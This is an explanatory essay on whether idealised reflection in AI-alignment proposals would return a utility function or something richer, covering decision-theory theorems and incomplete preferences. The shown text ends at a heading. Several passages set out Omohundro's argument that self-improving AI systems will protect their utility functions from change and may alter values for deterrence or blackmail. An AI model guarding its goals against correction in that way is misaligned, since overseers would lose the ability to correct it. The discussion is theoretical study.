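# Does idealised reflection return a utility function or something richer?

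## The reflection process and the assumed form of its output

Idealised reflection is a hypothetical process in which people deliberate with far more time, information and help than they have, and whose result someone treats as authoritative. Moral philosophers have long used versions of the idea to explain what is good for a person, as opposed to what she happens to want today. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have proposed using it to set the goals of very capable AI systems. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about, so these researchers would define the goal indirectly, as whatever such a process would conclude.

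Most arguments about idealised reflection concern what people would conclude. A prior question is what form their conclusions would take.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to accept a job abroad or stay near her ageing parents, and a friend asks what she would want after ten years of good thinking about it. She might rank staying first, going for two years second, and going for good last. She might give a principle, such as that she shouldn't leave people who depend on her unless they agree to it. Or she might say that she expects to see the whole matter differently by then, and that he should ask her again later. None of these answers is obviously defective, but a friend who had to decide on her behalf would need to use each one differently. Given the ranking, he would pick the top option. Given the principle, he would first check whether her parents depend on her and, if so, whether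 they agree to her leaving. Given the last answer, he would keep her options open and ask her again later.

The output form of reflection is the kind of object it returns. Form is separate from content, because two people can both return a ranking but place every item differently.

### What a utility function contains

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected number. A gamble here is any choice with an uncertain result, and its expected number is the average of its possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

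The woman's three outcomes can be given numbers, with 10 for moving abroad and thriving, 6 for staying, and 0 for moving abroad and being miserable. If *p* is her chance of thriving, moving has an expected value of 10*p*, which beats staying when *p* is above 0.6. If staying is given 9 instead of 6, the ranking is unchanged, but she should now move only if her chance of thriving is above 0.9. The numbers therefore show how much risk each improvement is worth, which a ranking alone does not. Their absolute size has no meaning, because doubling all three or adding five to each leaves every comparison unchanged.

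The function answers the friend's question very fully. It ranks every outcome against every other, so for any two, she either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Decision theorists call this property completeness. Given the probabilities, the function also ranks every gamble, so someone who has it doesn't need to ask her anything more about her values.

### Humans Reflecting on HRH

In July 2022 the alignment researcher Leo Gao described a reflection process centred on a utility function, which he called HRH, for "Humans Reflecting on HRH". The name is deliberately self-referential and echoes HCH, an older construction in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of the same arrangement. Gao offered HRH as one way to define the "long reflection" precisely. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible.

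The process runs in rounds. Each round starts with information from the real world and the utility function that the previous round produced. A human then deliberates for a while. Gao also allows the deliberator to act on the world by running experiments, using a computer, or even building powerful and trustworthy AI systems as assistants. At the end of the round, the deliberator produces an improved utility function and an improved reflection process for the next round to use.

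Write *U* for the utility function, *R* for the process and *w* for the information from the world. One round takes the pair (*U*, *R*) to a new pair (*U*′, *R*′):

*R*(*w*, *U*) = (*U*′, *R*′)

The next round applies the new process to the new function and fresh information, so that *R*′(*w*′, *U*′) = (*U*″, *R*″), and this step can be repeated any number of times.

In the woman's case, *R* might be a month alone with a notebook. By the end she has changed some of her numbers, perhaps because she noticed she had been counting her parents' worries and ignoring their wishes. She has also decided that a month alone is a poor way to think, so *R*′ is a year of discussion among five people, one of whom must always argue the other side. These five may replace themselves with people they consider wiser, or replace the discussion with a method she could not have described during her month alone.

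Gao also describes the self-rewriting definition as a single function that never changes. The function takes a program, and perhaps some additional inputs, runs the program, and returns the new program that results. The permanent rule is that each step determines the method of the next. Similarly, a club might have one permanent rule, that each year's committee writes the rules for the next year, while everything else about the club can change.

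HRH is a thought experiment that Gao did not think anyone could build. He published it in *Alignment Stream of Thought*, a series that opens with a warning that its contents are rough, unfinished and more likely than his other work to lose his endorsement later. He claimed that HRH is the best achievable reflection process up to constant factors, but left open whether its rounds converge. He also listed smaller gaps. He had no method for getting a provisional answer before the process ends, though he suggested estimating probabilities for the final answer. And once the deliberators interact with the outside world, HRH's output no longer depends only on its stated inputs, so it is no longer a pure function and the mathematical description does not quite fit.

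A commenter objected that the definition assumes the output is a utility function. The commenter argued that anyone trying to define the best that people could do should be careful with this assumption, because people might discover on reflection that some other kind of output is better.

In the output pair, *R* can become anything, but *U* must remain a utility function, even if all its numbers change. Suppose that in round forty the deliberators become convinced that some of the woman's options have no exact exchange rate, and that any number they wrote down would be made up. They can write this conviction into *R*″ as advice to their successors, but they still have to give their verdict in numbers.

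Gao's own redescription makes the restriction look less necessary. The function that runs whatever program it receives passes along programs, which can contain a utility function, a constitution or a list of unresolved doubts equally well, so nothing in the loop requires a numerical verdict. Numbers matter when somebody outside the loop wants to use the result, and Gao had in mind an AI system that would optimise for the verdict from then on. A system built to maximise an expected number needs a number. That is a sensible engineering reason for the format, but it is little evidence of what good reflection would produce if nobody had specified the format.

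The commenter shows only that HRH builds in an assumption. They don't propose a better output, and people who reflected well might return a utility function anyway.

### What the related proposals return

HRH is one of several proposals that specify values by pointing to a process that would find them, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. These proposals differ considerably in how much they fix about the output, and the oldest fixes the least.

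*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, which is roughly what he would choose if he knew better. The proposal extends this idea to humanity. An AI system would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that people would share and that hold steady as the extrapolation continues.

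The output of this process need not be a utility function. Yudkowsky describes coherent extrapolated volition as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what solution people want, rather than the solution itself. The procedure may rewrite or replace itself, and his examples of what humanity's volition might then write include an optimisation process, a legislative procedure and a constitution. Even the assumption that people would want a volition-extrapolating AI is open to revision, since they might prefer to run code that does something else. The process may also return no answer, because the young AI should not guess if the extrapolation turns out too unpredictable or self-contradictory. It should instead leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way.

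Yudkowsky did not tie the proposal to utility functions because he did not think human psychology runs on them. Choosing that formalism already implies some mismatch with the decisions people make. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a mailing-list message of 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) argues that people are not expected utility maximisers, so they have no utility function to copy into a machine, as the naive plan would require. He would rather treat a person as a decision process that outputs preferences, and a utility function as one of several possible summaries of that process, which can fail.

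The message therefore replaces the question "What would extrapolated humankind want?" with "What would extrapolated humankind decide?" The second question is more general, because people can decide whether to look for the best option or settle for a good enough one, and whether to use a version of the theory that allows infinite utilities. A utility function can't easily make these decisions for them, because the decisions are about whether to use a utility function and which kind. In support, Yudkowsky points out that the original mathematics started with decisions. If a set of decisions obeys certain consistency conditions, one can summarise it with expected utility and then infer the wants.

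A process that might return a constitution, a god or a puff of smoke is hard to state mathematically. The later proposals are more precise because they specify exactly what type of object the process must return.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made the first serious attempt. As far as he knew, his proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible if a system pursued it without restriction, though he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it, the proposal models one human brain mathematically and specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. *U* is whatever utility function the brain comes up with. The definition resembles "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100", which picks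 out one number exactly though nobody can compute it, so an AI system would have to act on its best guesses about *U*.

So reflection returns a utility function here because the definition calls for one. It is arguable how much this constrained the process. In the discussion that followed, one participant observed that the hypothetical process would probably output a single number, which the AI would then try to influence, rather than a goal specification. The people inside the process could make that number depend on anything, including a better procedure they devised. This can restore much of the openness of the 2004 proposal, though the final result must still be a quantity.

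Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, proposes scoring actions instead of possible worlds. In the familiar version, the utility of a possible world is how good Christiano would judge it to be after idealised reflection. To choose an action, a system also needs beliefs about which worlds are likely and an account of what it means for an action to bring one about, and philosophers disagree about that account. In the essay's alternative, the value of an action is how good he would judge the action itself to be after idealised reflection, so his reflection settles the decision theory along with the values. He might also find actions easier to judge because they are "close to home", whereas possible worlds are enormous and judging them properly might require becoming a very different sort of person.

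Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), developed in a series of posts, several of them from 2023, comes closest to HRH in its mechanics. A user's computer generates a gigabyte of random data, the "question", which serves only to mark a unique spot in the history of the world. Some time later the user stores an "answer". The AI system's goal refers to what the answer would have contained in an alternative history where the question was a text asking what the utility function should be. The user in that history does not have to work out the utility function within a single run. She may reply with a mathematical expression that includes another query, addressed to another run of the same interval and containing her notes so far. She can chain as many of these queries as she likes, with each run passing its progress to the next, much as one round of HRH does.

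The formal version, in Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, has the process return a function that scores the AI's possible actions instead of a utility function. Leake and Persson considered asking for a proper utility function over worlds but decided that it would add a constraint with no visible benefit. Uncertainty about where in the universe the question is located can produce several candidate scorings, which the formalism then combines. The simple method is to average them, but Leake and Persson also suggest a bargaining rule that would make it harder for threats against one scoring to benefit another.

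Scoring actions is less restrictive than scoring outcomes. The woman could give a low score to breaking a promise as such, without having to identify a bad outcome. But the output must still assign a number to every option, because the formalism treats each possible answer as a mathematical expression and gives weight only to those that evaluate to a scoring function. Even a wise page of prose explaining why two options can't be compared would get no weight. "Ask me again later" can be expressed as a further query, but a chain of queries that never ends in a scoring function gets no weight either.

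Serious arguments support five of the possible results of the woman's ten years of thinking. She might return a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome and so ranks all gambles. She might return a weaker ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. A set of utility functions, for example, would rank the pairs on which they all agree and leave the rest unranked. Her valuation might still be unfinished, assigning values directly to propositions such as "I live near my parents", which she refines as she thinks of new distinctions, without having to value complete possible worlds. She might return a structure of reasons, which specifies which properties of an option matter in which contexts and how bundles of those properties weigh against each other. Or she might return a procedure for making and revising decisions, including decisions about the procedure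 itself.

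## The case that ideal reflection returns a utility function

The argument for a utility function starts from a few rules about preference that most people accept on first hearing. A theorem shows that anyone who obeys these rules has a utility function. People who reflected well would presumably notice where they broke the rules and want to stop. If so, reflection would lead them to a utility function even if nobody had required one.

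### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in 1947. It concerns an agent's preferences among gambles, where a certain outcome counts as a gamble with only one possible result. Write *L* ≽ *M* if the agent likes *L* at least as much as *M*, *L* ≻ *M* if she strictly prefers *L*, and *L* ~ *M* if she is exactly indifferent. The mixture *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* is a gamble that gives *L* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise. There are four axioms:

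- Completeness: for any *L* and *M*, either *L* ≽ *M* or *M* ≽ *L*. If both hold, she is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N*. Her preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if *L* ≽ *M* ≽ *N*, then *M* ~ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* for some probability *p*. Nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it stops mattering in proportion.
- Independence: for any *N* and any *p* above 0, *L* ≽ *M* exactly when *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≽ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*. Mixing the same chance of the same third gamble into both options does not change which she prefers.

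An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if she has a utility function *u* such that *L* ≽ *M* exactly when the expected value of *u* under *L* is at least as high as under *M*.

We can derive the numbers from the preferences of the woman with the job offer. Her best outcome is thriving abroad and her worst is being miserable there. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good to her as some gamble between the best and the worst. She was indifferent between staying at home and a 0.6 chance of thriving, so *u*(staying) = 0.6. Suppose two years abroad followed by a return home is as good to her as a 0.8 chance. Independence lets her replace each result of a coin toss between staying and the two years with its equivalent gamble, so the toss is as good to her as a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 chance of thriving. That is also the toss's expected value under *u*. The same replacement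 turns every gamble into some chance of the best outcome, and she prefers whichever gamble gives her the higher chance.

The function is unique up to its scale and zero point, so any other function that represents the same preferences has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than 0. Her earlier numbers, 10, 6 and 0, are these numbers multiplied by ten. Whatever the scale and zero point, the step from misery to staying is one and a half times the step from staying to thriving.

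The theorem puts almost no limit on what the agent wants. Someone who cares only about how often a robot's arm twitches can satisfy the axioms. The axioms also allow an agent to be cautious about money. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she will take a certain $100,000 over a coin toss between $10,000 and $200,000, even though the toss pays more on average. She can't be cautious about utility itself, because her utility function already includes her attitude to risk. People who find utility functions crude or greedy are often objecting to particular functions, and reflection could return a better one.

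### The money pump

The usual defence of the axioms is that violating them leaves the agent worse off by her own standards. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the simplest case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles, wasting time and energy without ever improving its position.

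A dealer can exploit these circular preferences with a money pump. Suppose a traveller with these preferences has a ticket to Chicago and $300, and will pay $10 to exchange any ticket for one she prefers. The dealer gives her a New York ticket for her Chicago ticket and $10, then a Memphis ticket for the New York ticket and $10, then the original Chicago ticket for the Memphis ticket and $10. She now has her original ticket back but only $270. After ten rounds she has a ticket to Chicago and no money, even though she approved of every trade.

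No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would need *u*(Memphis) > *u*(New York) > *u*(Chicago) > *u*(Memphis), which would make *u*(Memphis) greater than itself.

She might keep her preferences and refuse the first trade because she can see where it leads. This saves her money, but she ends up in Chicago after turning down a city she prefers at a price she was willing to pay. Repairing the cycle works better. If she comes to prefer Memphis to Chicago, the dealer earns $20 and then has nothing to sell her, and she goes to the city she likes best. If she becomes indifferent among all three cities, he earns nothing. Both repairs defeat the dealer, but they differ on where she should go. The money pump is therefore an argument about the form of her preferences and gives her very little help with their content.

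Cyclic preferences can waste people's time when they reflect, even if no dealer is there to take their money. A traveller might prefer New York to Chicago, Memphis to New York, and Chicago to Memphis. If she is deciding where to go and switches whenever she remembers a city she prefers, her thoughts will circle through the three cities for as long as she lets them. A reflection process that relied on such preferences would never reach a choice.

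Agents with cyclic preferences are the easiest to exploit. Decision theorists have also devised ways to exploit agents whose preferences violate completeness or independence, but these are much more controversial.

### From exploitable preferences to self-repair

An agent could have exploitable preferences and never change them, but Omohundro claims that an agent able to redesign itself will change them. In the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

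He starts from the fact that a change to a system's own software affects everything it does afterwards. The system therefore has equally good reasons to improve its software and to avoid changing its goals by accident. Its later versions will modify themselves too, so it needs to give them a clear statement of its goals. If it wants to play both chess and checkers, the statement must include how much each game matters.

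Omohundro then uses the expected utility theorem to argue that a system that studies and improves its own design will end up maximising the expected value of an explicit utility function and protecting that function from change. Competitors and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, but such a system can look for all its weaknesses and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) treats any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement.

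The deliberators in HRH could do the same with each verdict they inherit. If they found that someone's preferences were circular, they could show her, and she would probably agree that she had made a mistake. After enough corrections her preferences would satisfy the axioms, and by the theorem a utility function would represent them.

Another argument is that a utility function may be stable under reflection. A person who has one and considers replacing it must judge the replacement by the function she already has, and by that standard, acting on any other function will usually do worse. So even if reflection passed through many other kinds of output, it might stop changing once it reached a utility function.

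These arguments add several premises to the theorem. The agent must be able to see her preferences and change them. She must regard exploitability as a fault in her preferences rather than a nuisance she can avoid by staying away from dealers. The repair must do less harm than the fault, counting the loss of anything she valued that the repair destroys. And she must have no stronger reason to stay as she is, such as friends who trust her because she does not calculate. According to a comment in the discussion of *Agency is not a natural kind*, the underlying assumption is that agents will inevitably seek to become rational.

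Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, accept that an AI system could develop as Omohundro describes, but they are much less confident that most systems would. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes more computation than any real agent has, so an agent can gain only part of the benefit of becoming rational. A group might also agree to forgo individual rationality to preserve cohesion. And utility maximisers tend to sacrifice everything outside the function for the smallest gain within it. An agent without a utility function could therefore decide that acquiring one was too dangerous, since it might permanently lose any values it had failed to include.

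They also note that an agent that is exploitable in theory may rarely be exploited in practice. People buy extended warranties, but they rarely lose money to the same blatant trick repeatedly. Some people even refuse on principle to become more rational. The Puritan John Cotton, for example, thought that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. An agent that is not yet a utility maximiser has no reason to share a utility maximiser's view that small avoidable losses are intolerable.

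That last point is the most damaging because it makes the self-repair argument partly circular. The agent has a reason to become a utility maximiser only if she already cares about small losses the way a utility maximiser does.

Idealised reflection helps with some of the other objections. People with centuries to think would have less trouble with the calculations, and could check carefully whether each repair would destroy something they value. But reflection also removes much of the original motive for making repairs, since nobody inside the process is taking their money. The argument then depends on whether they would object to an inconsistency for its own sake. Most people probably would if it were a preference cycle as obvious as the traveller's.

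Stability also has exceptions, some of which Omohundro describes himself. In a conflict, a system might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, to its utility function and show the new function to its opponent to deter an attack. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends the idea to cooperation, bargaining, promises and blackmail. Such an agent would change its values depending on whom it had to deal with. It would still have a utility function after each change, so these cases are evidence against the function's content being stable, but not against the agent having a utility function.

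### Whether minds could grow into something else

In December 2024 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, asked whether a utility maximiser is the only thing a mind can mature into. Her essay, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, uses "VNM-agent" for an entity that has a fixed utility function and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. She suspects that there are several simple mathematical models of how to be a mind, each stable under its own simplifying assumptions, and that people who take one as a role model will get better at being that kind of mind, at least for a while. If she is right, people whose reflection led them to a utility function might have arrived there because they had read decision theory.

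Salamon's most concrete candidate for an alternative is an economy, which has no fixed utility function because actors with different goals gain and lose influence over time. If some actors care a great deal about floods, they will spend money preparing once a flood becomes a real possibility, and if it never comes they will have less influence over what happens next. The economy's preferences in the dry future therefore depend on whether a flood was possible, which violates independence. Even so, economies persist and become more capable. Salamon says she has no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from invaders, thieves and people who would take over its central bank, but she has no account of how a VNM-agent stops new goals from taking over parts of its processor either.

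In the discussion that followed, she listed assumptions she thinks the theorem needs to apply to real minds. The agent can choose whatever it likes without losing control of itself, whereas a ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose office. Keeping control takes no resources, whereas a company that hires brilliant young scientists has to spend some to make sure they don't disrupt its goals. The agent can't gain anything by changing who it is, for instance by adopting the ethics its prospective friends want. It cares about results and has no preferences about how it decides. Its thoughts refer reliably to things in the outside world.

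The best defence of the utility function came from a commenter named Habryka, who denied that most of these are assumptions of the theorem. In his view, an agent is a VNM-agent roughly if nobody can construct a series of bets that it will accept and is certain to lose. He thinks people wrongly imagine a specific mental architecture instead. A VNM-agent can care about its friends and its own thought processes, and it doesn't need access to the function that describes its behaviour. Habryka says he doesn't know what he cares about and is many steps of reflection away from coherent values, but he still wouldn't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another one back unless he really likes riding in taxis.

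This makes the view much easier to accept, but it also weakens the view somewhat. The deliberators in HRH could pass Habryka's test with a set of habits that nobody had translated into numbers.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument is circular unless the agent cares only about the state of the world in the distant future. Someone who also cares about how she acts can learn that her behaviour is exploitable and still want to behave that way. He thinks many such desires are also stable. A person who wants to be honest will judge any plan to change herself by that standard, and a plan to stop caring about honesty will score badly. So stability does not favour goals about future outcomes over goals about conduct as clearly as Omohundro's argument suggests.

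Byrnes grants that, other things equal, agents who care only about the distant future will have more effect on it. Salamon was not sure that they would displace other agents. A mind that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general, because it would not have to spend resources supervising them.

Another commenter treated coherence as one of several pressures on a mind. The risk of being exploited pushes the mind towards a utility function, while limited computing power or the need to be a good partner may push it elsewhere. If one assumes those other pressures away, a pure utility maximiser remains. This seems the most plausible reading of the money pump. The traveller has a good reason to repair her cyclic preferences, though in another case she might have a stronger reason to keep them.

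The discussion also raised a problem with continuity, which gets less attention than the other axioms. A parent might give top priority to minimising the number of her children who die during her lifetime, and use everything else she values only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but no single real number per outcome can represent them. That takes two numbers, a first-priority score and a second-priority score. This output is slightly richer than a utility function, but strange to live by. Another participant pointed out that the surest way to minimise the first score is to have no children. The smallest difference in risk to a child would also outweigh everything else, so the second score would hardly ever decide anything.

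### From one person to many

Proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition seek a verdict for humanity as a whole. If each person's reflection returned a utility function, then under certain conditions the group's verdict would be one too, and it would have a very simple form, as the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955.

Suppose that *n* people have utility functions *u*₁ to *uₙ*, and that the group has its own preferences over the same gambles, which also satisfy the four axioms. Harsanyi adds a condition that links the two, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if every person is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent as well. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

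*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *aₙuₙ* + *b*

If the group must also prefer any gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive.

A two-person case shows why a group has to add its members' utilities. The woman and her brother must decide whether to sell their parents' old house, keep it, or rent it out. She most wants to sell it, he most wants to keep it, and for each of them renting is halfway between the best and worst results. The group could add the siblings' utilities or count only the utility of whoever does worse.

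| Option | Her utility | His utility | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rent out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss between selling and keeping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both siblings are indifferent between renting and the coin toss, because each expects 0.5 either way. A group that adds their utilities is indifferent too, since the sum is 1 in both cases. A group that counts only the lower utility gives renting 0.5 and the toss 0, because one sibling will end up with 0 however the coin lands. It therefore prefers renting, although neither sibling does. A group that adds with unequal weights is still indifferent. If her utility counts double, selling scores 2, keeping scores 1, and renting and the toss both score 1.5.

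The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so the sister could report her utilities from 0 to 10 and seem to have ten times as much at stake. The group must find some other way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The siblings must also agree on the probabilities. If she expects the roof to last and he expects it to collapse, renting is a different gamble for each of them. Idealisation helps here, because people who reflected together with full information might well come to share probabilities.

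The group itself must also satisfy independence, a requirement many people reject. With equal weights, the siblings as a group must be indifferent among selling, keeping and tossing a coin, and no weights can rank the toss above both other options. Yet plenty of families would toss the coin because it gives each person a fair chance.

Armstrong raises a different difficulty in *Combining individual preference utility functions*. He says the obvious way to combine people's utilities is to weight each by its intensity, add them up and maximise the total. But many preferences are about how other people live. If a man strongly wants his neighbour to change her religion, a simple sum counts his wish alongside her wish to keep it, and Harsanyi's conditions give no reason to leave his out.

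### Two attempts to construct the function

The theorems show that sufficiently consistent people have utility functions. Actual people are not that consistent, so anyone who wants a utility function for them has to construct it. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a method in a 2019 research agenda and explained it in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

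Armstrong had earlier helped prove that nobody can infer a person's preferences from her behaviour without assuming something about how rational she is. If she loses at chess, she may have played badly or wanted to lose. He therefore looks for preferences in the mental models people think with. Someone going to the cinema may imagine the evening with and without a friend and judge that it would be better with the friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, because it compares two situations that differ in one respect and ignores nearly everything else.

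At any moment a person has only a few such models in mind, so the method must find the others by asking short hypothetical questions, chosen to avoid pushing her into new opinions. It then groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to cover all possible situations, and weights each by how strongly she holds it. By default, it adds up preferences about the world, and most conflicts end in compromise because few preferences are exact opposites. It handles preferences about her own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, more delicately, so that none is compromised too much.

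People also have preferences about their preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, and these can raise or lower the weights of the others. Suppose the woman's wish for impressive work has weight 4 and her wish to live near her parents has weight 3. Counting only these two, she should move abroad. But she also wishes she cared less about impressing people. If this meta-preference is strong enough to reduce the first weight from 4 to 2, she should stay. Meta-preferences have levels, and each level can adjust only those below it, although a vague ideal need not overrule a strong love. Some meta-preferences concern the method itself, such as a philosopher's wish that simpler principles count for more. Armstrong has no settled treatment for meta-preferences that refer to themselves. His most worrying example is the common human tendency to reject any set of values because someone else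 imposed it.

Armstrong knows that human preferences are far from a utility function. He aims for one because he expects it to be more stable than other forms when an agent modifies itself, and easier to transfer from one agent to another. If people's values are going to settle anyway, he would rather build something stable at the start than let them drift until they happen to stop.

He distrusts idealised reflection for the same reason. In the interview, he says that being consistent by one's own standards is only a local condition, so a person could drift arbitrarily far from her present values before satisfying it. He wants a result that is both consistent and close to her starting values. His agenda therefore gives limited support to the claim that reflection would return a utility function. The agenda produces one through default rules that he included partly to guarantee an answer.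 A person's meta-preferences can override many of those rules but can't change the kind of output.

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, which Ku first released as computer code, stays closer to reflection. Ku defines a person's "rational utility function" as the one that the person's brain would reach through its own decision process if it made better decisions and the person's values were not distorted along the way. These are higher-order decisions about what to value and how to decide. A decision is better if it does more to satisfy the criteria the person already uses for such questions. A distortion is any change in the person's values that those criteria do not govern, such as one due to noise, bias or mere association.

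Brains are too messy for anyone to read these criteria from them and apply them directly, so Ku's procedure simulates many ways the brain might continue and combines the results. These continuations could end up far from the original person, so Ku adds a requirement called agential identity, which favours continuations whose values have changed only for reasons that person would accept.

A reader asked how to tell a distortion from a taste, since one person's bias may be another's preference. Ku answered that the distinction depends on her own higher-order criteria, and that such criteria probably overlap among humans without being the same. This avoids imposing anyone else's standards on her, but it assumes that a brain contains criteria definite enough to make the distinction.

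Another reader pointed out that Ku's rule for combining people's values only ranked outcomes, so it could not compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and proposed having the individual functions rank gambles as well as outcomes.

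## The case for a weaker ordering

The methods Armstrong and Ku proposed both end with a single number for each outcome. Deliberators who concluded that some options have no exact exchange rate would have to reject one of the four axioms. Completeness is the obvious one to reject. They could instead reject independence, which would give a different kind of ordering.

### A set of utility functions

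Suppose a student has no preference between a career in law, A, and a career in music, B. To test whether she is exactly indifferent, a friend asks her to imagine the law career with slightly lower pay, A-. If she were indifferent between A and B, the pay cut would make her prefer music. But she still has no preference between A- and B, although she clearly prefers A to A-.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this attitude a preferential gap. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg need not make someone prefer it, though it would if they valued the two exactly equally.

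No single utility function fits the student. It would have to give A the same number as B, and A- the same number as B, so A and A- would have the same number as well. But two functions together fit her very well:

| Option | *u*₁ | *u*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: law | 10 | 5 |
| A-: law, slightly lower pay | 9 | 4 |
| B: music | 5 | 10 |

The first might be how she values her life when she thinks about security, and the second how she values it when she thinks about making something of her own. If *U* is the set containing both functions, then for any two options or gambles *p* and *q*:

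*p* ≽ *q* exactly when, for every *u* in *U*, the expected value of *u* is at least as high under *p* as under *q*.

She prefers A to A- because it scores higher on both functions. She has a gap between A and B because A scores higher on one function and lower on the other. The rule also ranks many gambles. A fair coin toss between A and B scores 7.5 on each function, and one between A- and B scores 7, so she prefers the first toss even though she can't rank careers A and B.

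The economist Robert Aumann began the study of such preferences in 1962 by showing that, under suitable conditions, an agent who violates completeness still has a utility function that never contradicts the preferences she does have. Adding the student's two functions gives such a function: A scores 15, A- scores 13 and B scores 15. But the sum also ranks B above A-, a preference the student doesn't have, so nobody could recover her preferences from it. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that one can recover them from a set of functions, provided that the preferences satisfy independence and a form of continuity.

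Her probabilities may be imprecise too. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a different set of axioms, under which an agent's preferences reveal both her beliefs and her tastes. This leaves a set of expected utilities in which a prize's value can depend on the circumstances in which she receives it. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose ways to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are, with separate measures for beliefs and tastes. A reflection process that returned a set could therefore make measurable progress by shrinking it, even if it never reached a single function.

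A set of utility functions does not by itself determine what she may choose. Suppose a third career, C, teaching in a school, scores 6 on both functions. Neither law nor music beats it on both, because each scores below 6 on one. If she may choose anything that no single alternative beats, she may teach. Under the philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule, she may choose an option only if at least one function in the set ranks it first. Teaching fails this test even if the set also includes every weighted average of *u*₁ and *u*₂, because every average gives either law or music at least 7.5. So reflection would have to return a rule for choosing along with the set.

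### The money pump for gaps

An opponent of gaps can try the dealer's trick from the previous section. The student has a place at a law firm, A, and knows from the start that someone will make her two offers. The first is to exchange A for a place at a conservatory, B. She has no preference between them, so she might accept. The second is to exchange B for a place at a slightly worse-paid firm, A-. She has no preference here either, so she might accept again. She would then have A- when she could have kept A, which is better on both functions.

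The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. It is weaker than the traveller's cycle, in which the traveller wanted every trade. The student has nothing against either trade, but she could refuse either one without acting against her preferences.

Thornley turns this into a general policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you turned down earlier. After giving up A for B, the student would refuse A-. The policy won't stop her from taking the better of two remaining options, as long as she can foresee what she will face. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X and Z is worse than Y. The policy forbids Y, but by transitivity Z is also worse than X. Everything ahead of her was worse than X, so if she had foreseen this she would have taken X. Thornley's proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she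 knows which trades are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices. If she lacks the knowledge or the foresight, he argues, her loss is not evidence that her preferences are defective.

The policy makes her choices depend on her history. A student who once turned down A must refuse to trade B for A-, while a classmate with the same values who was never offered A may accept. This is odd, but it harms neither of them.

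Thornley also argues that the wider coherence argument rests on a mistake about what mathematicians have proved. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not stated in terms of exploitation. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, which do worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none, but it assumes completeness. When Omohundro claimed in 2007 to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities, he overlooked completeness and treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked everything. This weakens the self-repair argument considerably. Deliberators looking for exploitable faults would find the traveller's cycle, but they could leave the gap in the student's preferences if she had a suitable policy.

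*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves a more general result. Under its choice rule, an agent compares whole plans and discards any that is worse than another available plan. She may pick any of the rest, unless it is worse than a plan she could have chosen earlier. An agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even if she is uncertain about what will happen.

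### Agreeing in advance to fill the gaps

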